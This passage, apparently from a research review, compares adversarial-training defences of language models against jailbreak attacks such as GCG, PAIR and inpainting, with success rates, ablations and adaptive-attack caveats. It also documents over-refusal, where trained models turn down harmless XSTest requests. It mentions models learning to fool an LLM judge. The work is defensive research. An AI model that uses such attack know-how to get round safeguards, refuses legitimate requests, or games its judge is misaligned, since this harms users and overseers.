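| Qwen2.5-14B | Distributional adversarial training | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

The fall in the "any attack" column from 77% to 36% on Llama-3-8B is far too large to be chance, but it comes entirely from the inpainting attack, which generates its prompts the same way as the training data. Without that attack, at most 10% of requests would succeed against MixAT with GCG and at least 8% against distributional adversarial training, so the advantage would disappear. The tests also omit past-tense rewording and translation, the two failures that motivate the paper.

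Inpainting is still a realistic attack. The prompts it generated against Llama-3-8B worked on five other models much more often than GCG strings did, which supports the view that these prompts exploit a gap common to many training sets. The results show that training can close much of this gap for new requests, but not that it closes other gaps in the data.

The ablations support both parts of the method. Training on diffusion prompts without embedding perturbations gave good protection against inpainting but left the model vulnerable to random edits, which succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding the perturbations reduced this to zero. Increasing the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also matters, since training on 16 of the least effective prompts per behaviour left the success rate at 61%, higher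 than with a single effective prompt.

### Reweighting compared with widening

The two defences address different shortcomings, and one could combine them by applying WARDEN's weights to the diffusion prompts, though neither paper tries this. The filter in distributional adversarial training already does something similar by giving all the weight to the hardest 1.6% of the generated prompts. It does so once, before training, while WARDEN updates its weights in every batch.

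No test compares the two directly, and their published figures come from different requests, judges and attacks. Such differences can greatly change the results. For MixAT on Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 3.1%, while Hu and colleagues found that at least one attack succeeded on 77% of requests, even though they tested the stronger version, which also trains on GCG strings. I expect widening the set to matter more, because weights can't make up for a missing kind of prompt, but the evidence for this is indirect.

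### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so robustness figures mean little without also measuring how many harmless requests the model refuses. For example, WARDEN with CAPO roughly halved the average attack success rate on Zephyr-7B, but the model then answered only 47.5% of the harmless requests. With CAT on Llama-3-8B, the version of WARDEN that learns $\lambda$ stopped all four attacks, but the model answered 65% of the harmless requests.

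Even these figures probably understate how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, because the 40 requests used are easy. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, MixAT on Llama-3-8B answered 85% of the same 40 requests but complied with only 40.0% of XSTest, down from 98.0% before training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than two points. Xhonneux and colleagues note that such tests usually omit the chat format in which a model refuses, so over-refusal doesn't show up in the scores. Zhang and colleagues report multiple-choice scores and results on the 40 easy requests, but not on XSTest.

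Models can also learn to refuse requests because of how they are phrased. R2D2 refused harmless requests phrased as commands, like those in its training data, yet answered some harmful ones phrased politely. Answers to ordinary instructions can get worse too. Fu and Wang compared models' answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B's answers won 91% of the comparisons before CAT and 16% afterwards, while Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91% to 77%.

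Distributional adversarial training and CAT both lower XSTest compliance on Llama-3-8B from 66.0% to 46.4%. (The undefended model's 66.0% differs from the 98.0% above, so XSTest scores should be compared only within a paper.) When Hu and colleagues varied the training settings, their method resisted inpainting better than CAT and MixAT at similar levels of compliance. On Qwen2.5-14B, the version in the table complies less often than CAT but more often than MixAT with GCG.

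### Attacks adapted to the defence

GCG and PAIR are partly adaptive, because they search for prompts that work on the defended model. But neither defence paper reports an attack designed around the weaknesses of its own defence, as would be expected for an image classifier on RobustBench. The inpainting attack draws on 1,024 prompts generated in advance, so an attacker who selected prompts against the finished model might do better than 36%.

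Low success rates for GCG are especially doubtful evidence of robustness after embedding training. CAT made GCG much weaker on Llama-3-8B but did not weaken PAIR, which uses no gradients. This may be because embedding perturbations resemble GCG's odd strings more than PAIR's paraphrases. It could also be a form of gradient masking. WARDEN's tests can't distinguish these explanations because they leave out PAIR and the two other rewriting attacks that Dékány and colleagues found effective against CAT.

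Zhang and colleagues also average the success rate over attacks, whereas an attacker can try them all. For CAT with WARDEN on Mistral-7B, the average is 5.8%, but GCG alone succeeds on 17.5% of requests.

### Prompt formats and languages as environments

Invariant learning is another way to handle reworded prompts, by treating each wording of a request as an environment. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried this using the variance penalty from REx. They wrote each request in several forms. Some were multiple-choice questions that a program can mark reliably, and others were open-ended prompts in common jailbreak templates, whose answers a language model had to judge. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B by reinforcement learning and counted a request as correct only if the model handled every form of it safely.

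| Training | Similar prompts | Prompts built in a new way |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| With the REx penalty | 35.4% | 8.8% |
| With an anchored penalty | 84.6% | 60.8% |

REx made the model less consistent. Wang and colleagues point out that training can reduce the variance by making the easy form worse, the same effect as the negative weights that REx gives to easy attacks on images. With two forms, this happens once the penalty weight exceeds one divided by the gap in loss. Their anchored penalty treats the loss on the multiple-choice form as a fixed target and changes only the open-ended forms:

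$$\sum_{c\neq\text{anchor}}\big(R_c-R_{\text{anchor}}\big)^2 .$$

If the judge scores the open-ended answers higher than the anchor's, the penalty lowers those rewards, on the assumption that the model has learned to fool the judge. The gain on new prompts is large, and it also appeared with a second reinforcement learning algorithm, where consistency rose from 16.7% to 63.7%. However, the jailbreak templates were fixed, so this is evidence only of resistance to unfamiliar wording, since no attacker searched for a prompt that works.

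The available measurements of robustness across languages come from adding training data, not from using an invariance penalty. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) fine-tuned models on safety examples in 43 languages and found that the protection carried over to 16 others. The average attack success rate for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 fell from 3.3% to 0.9% on a separate set of harmful prompts in nine non-English languages.
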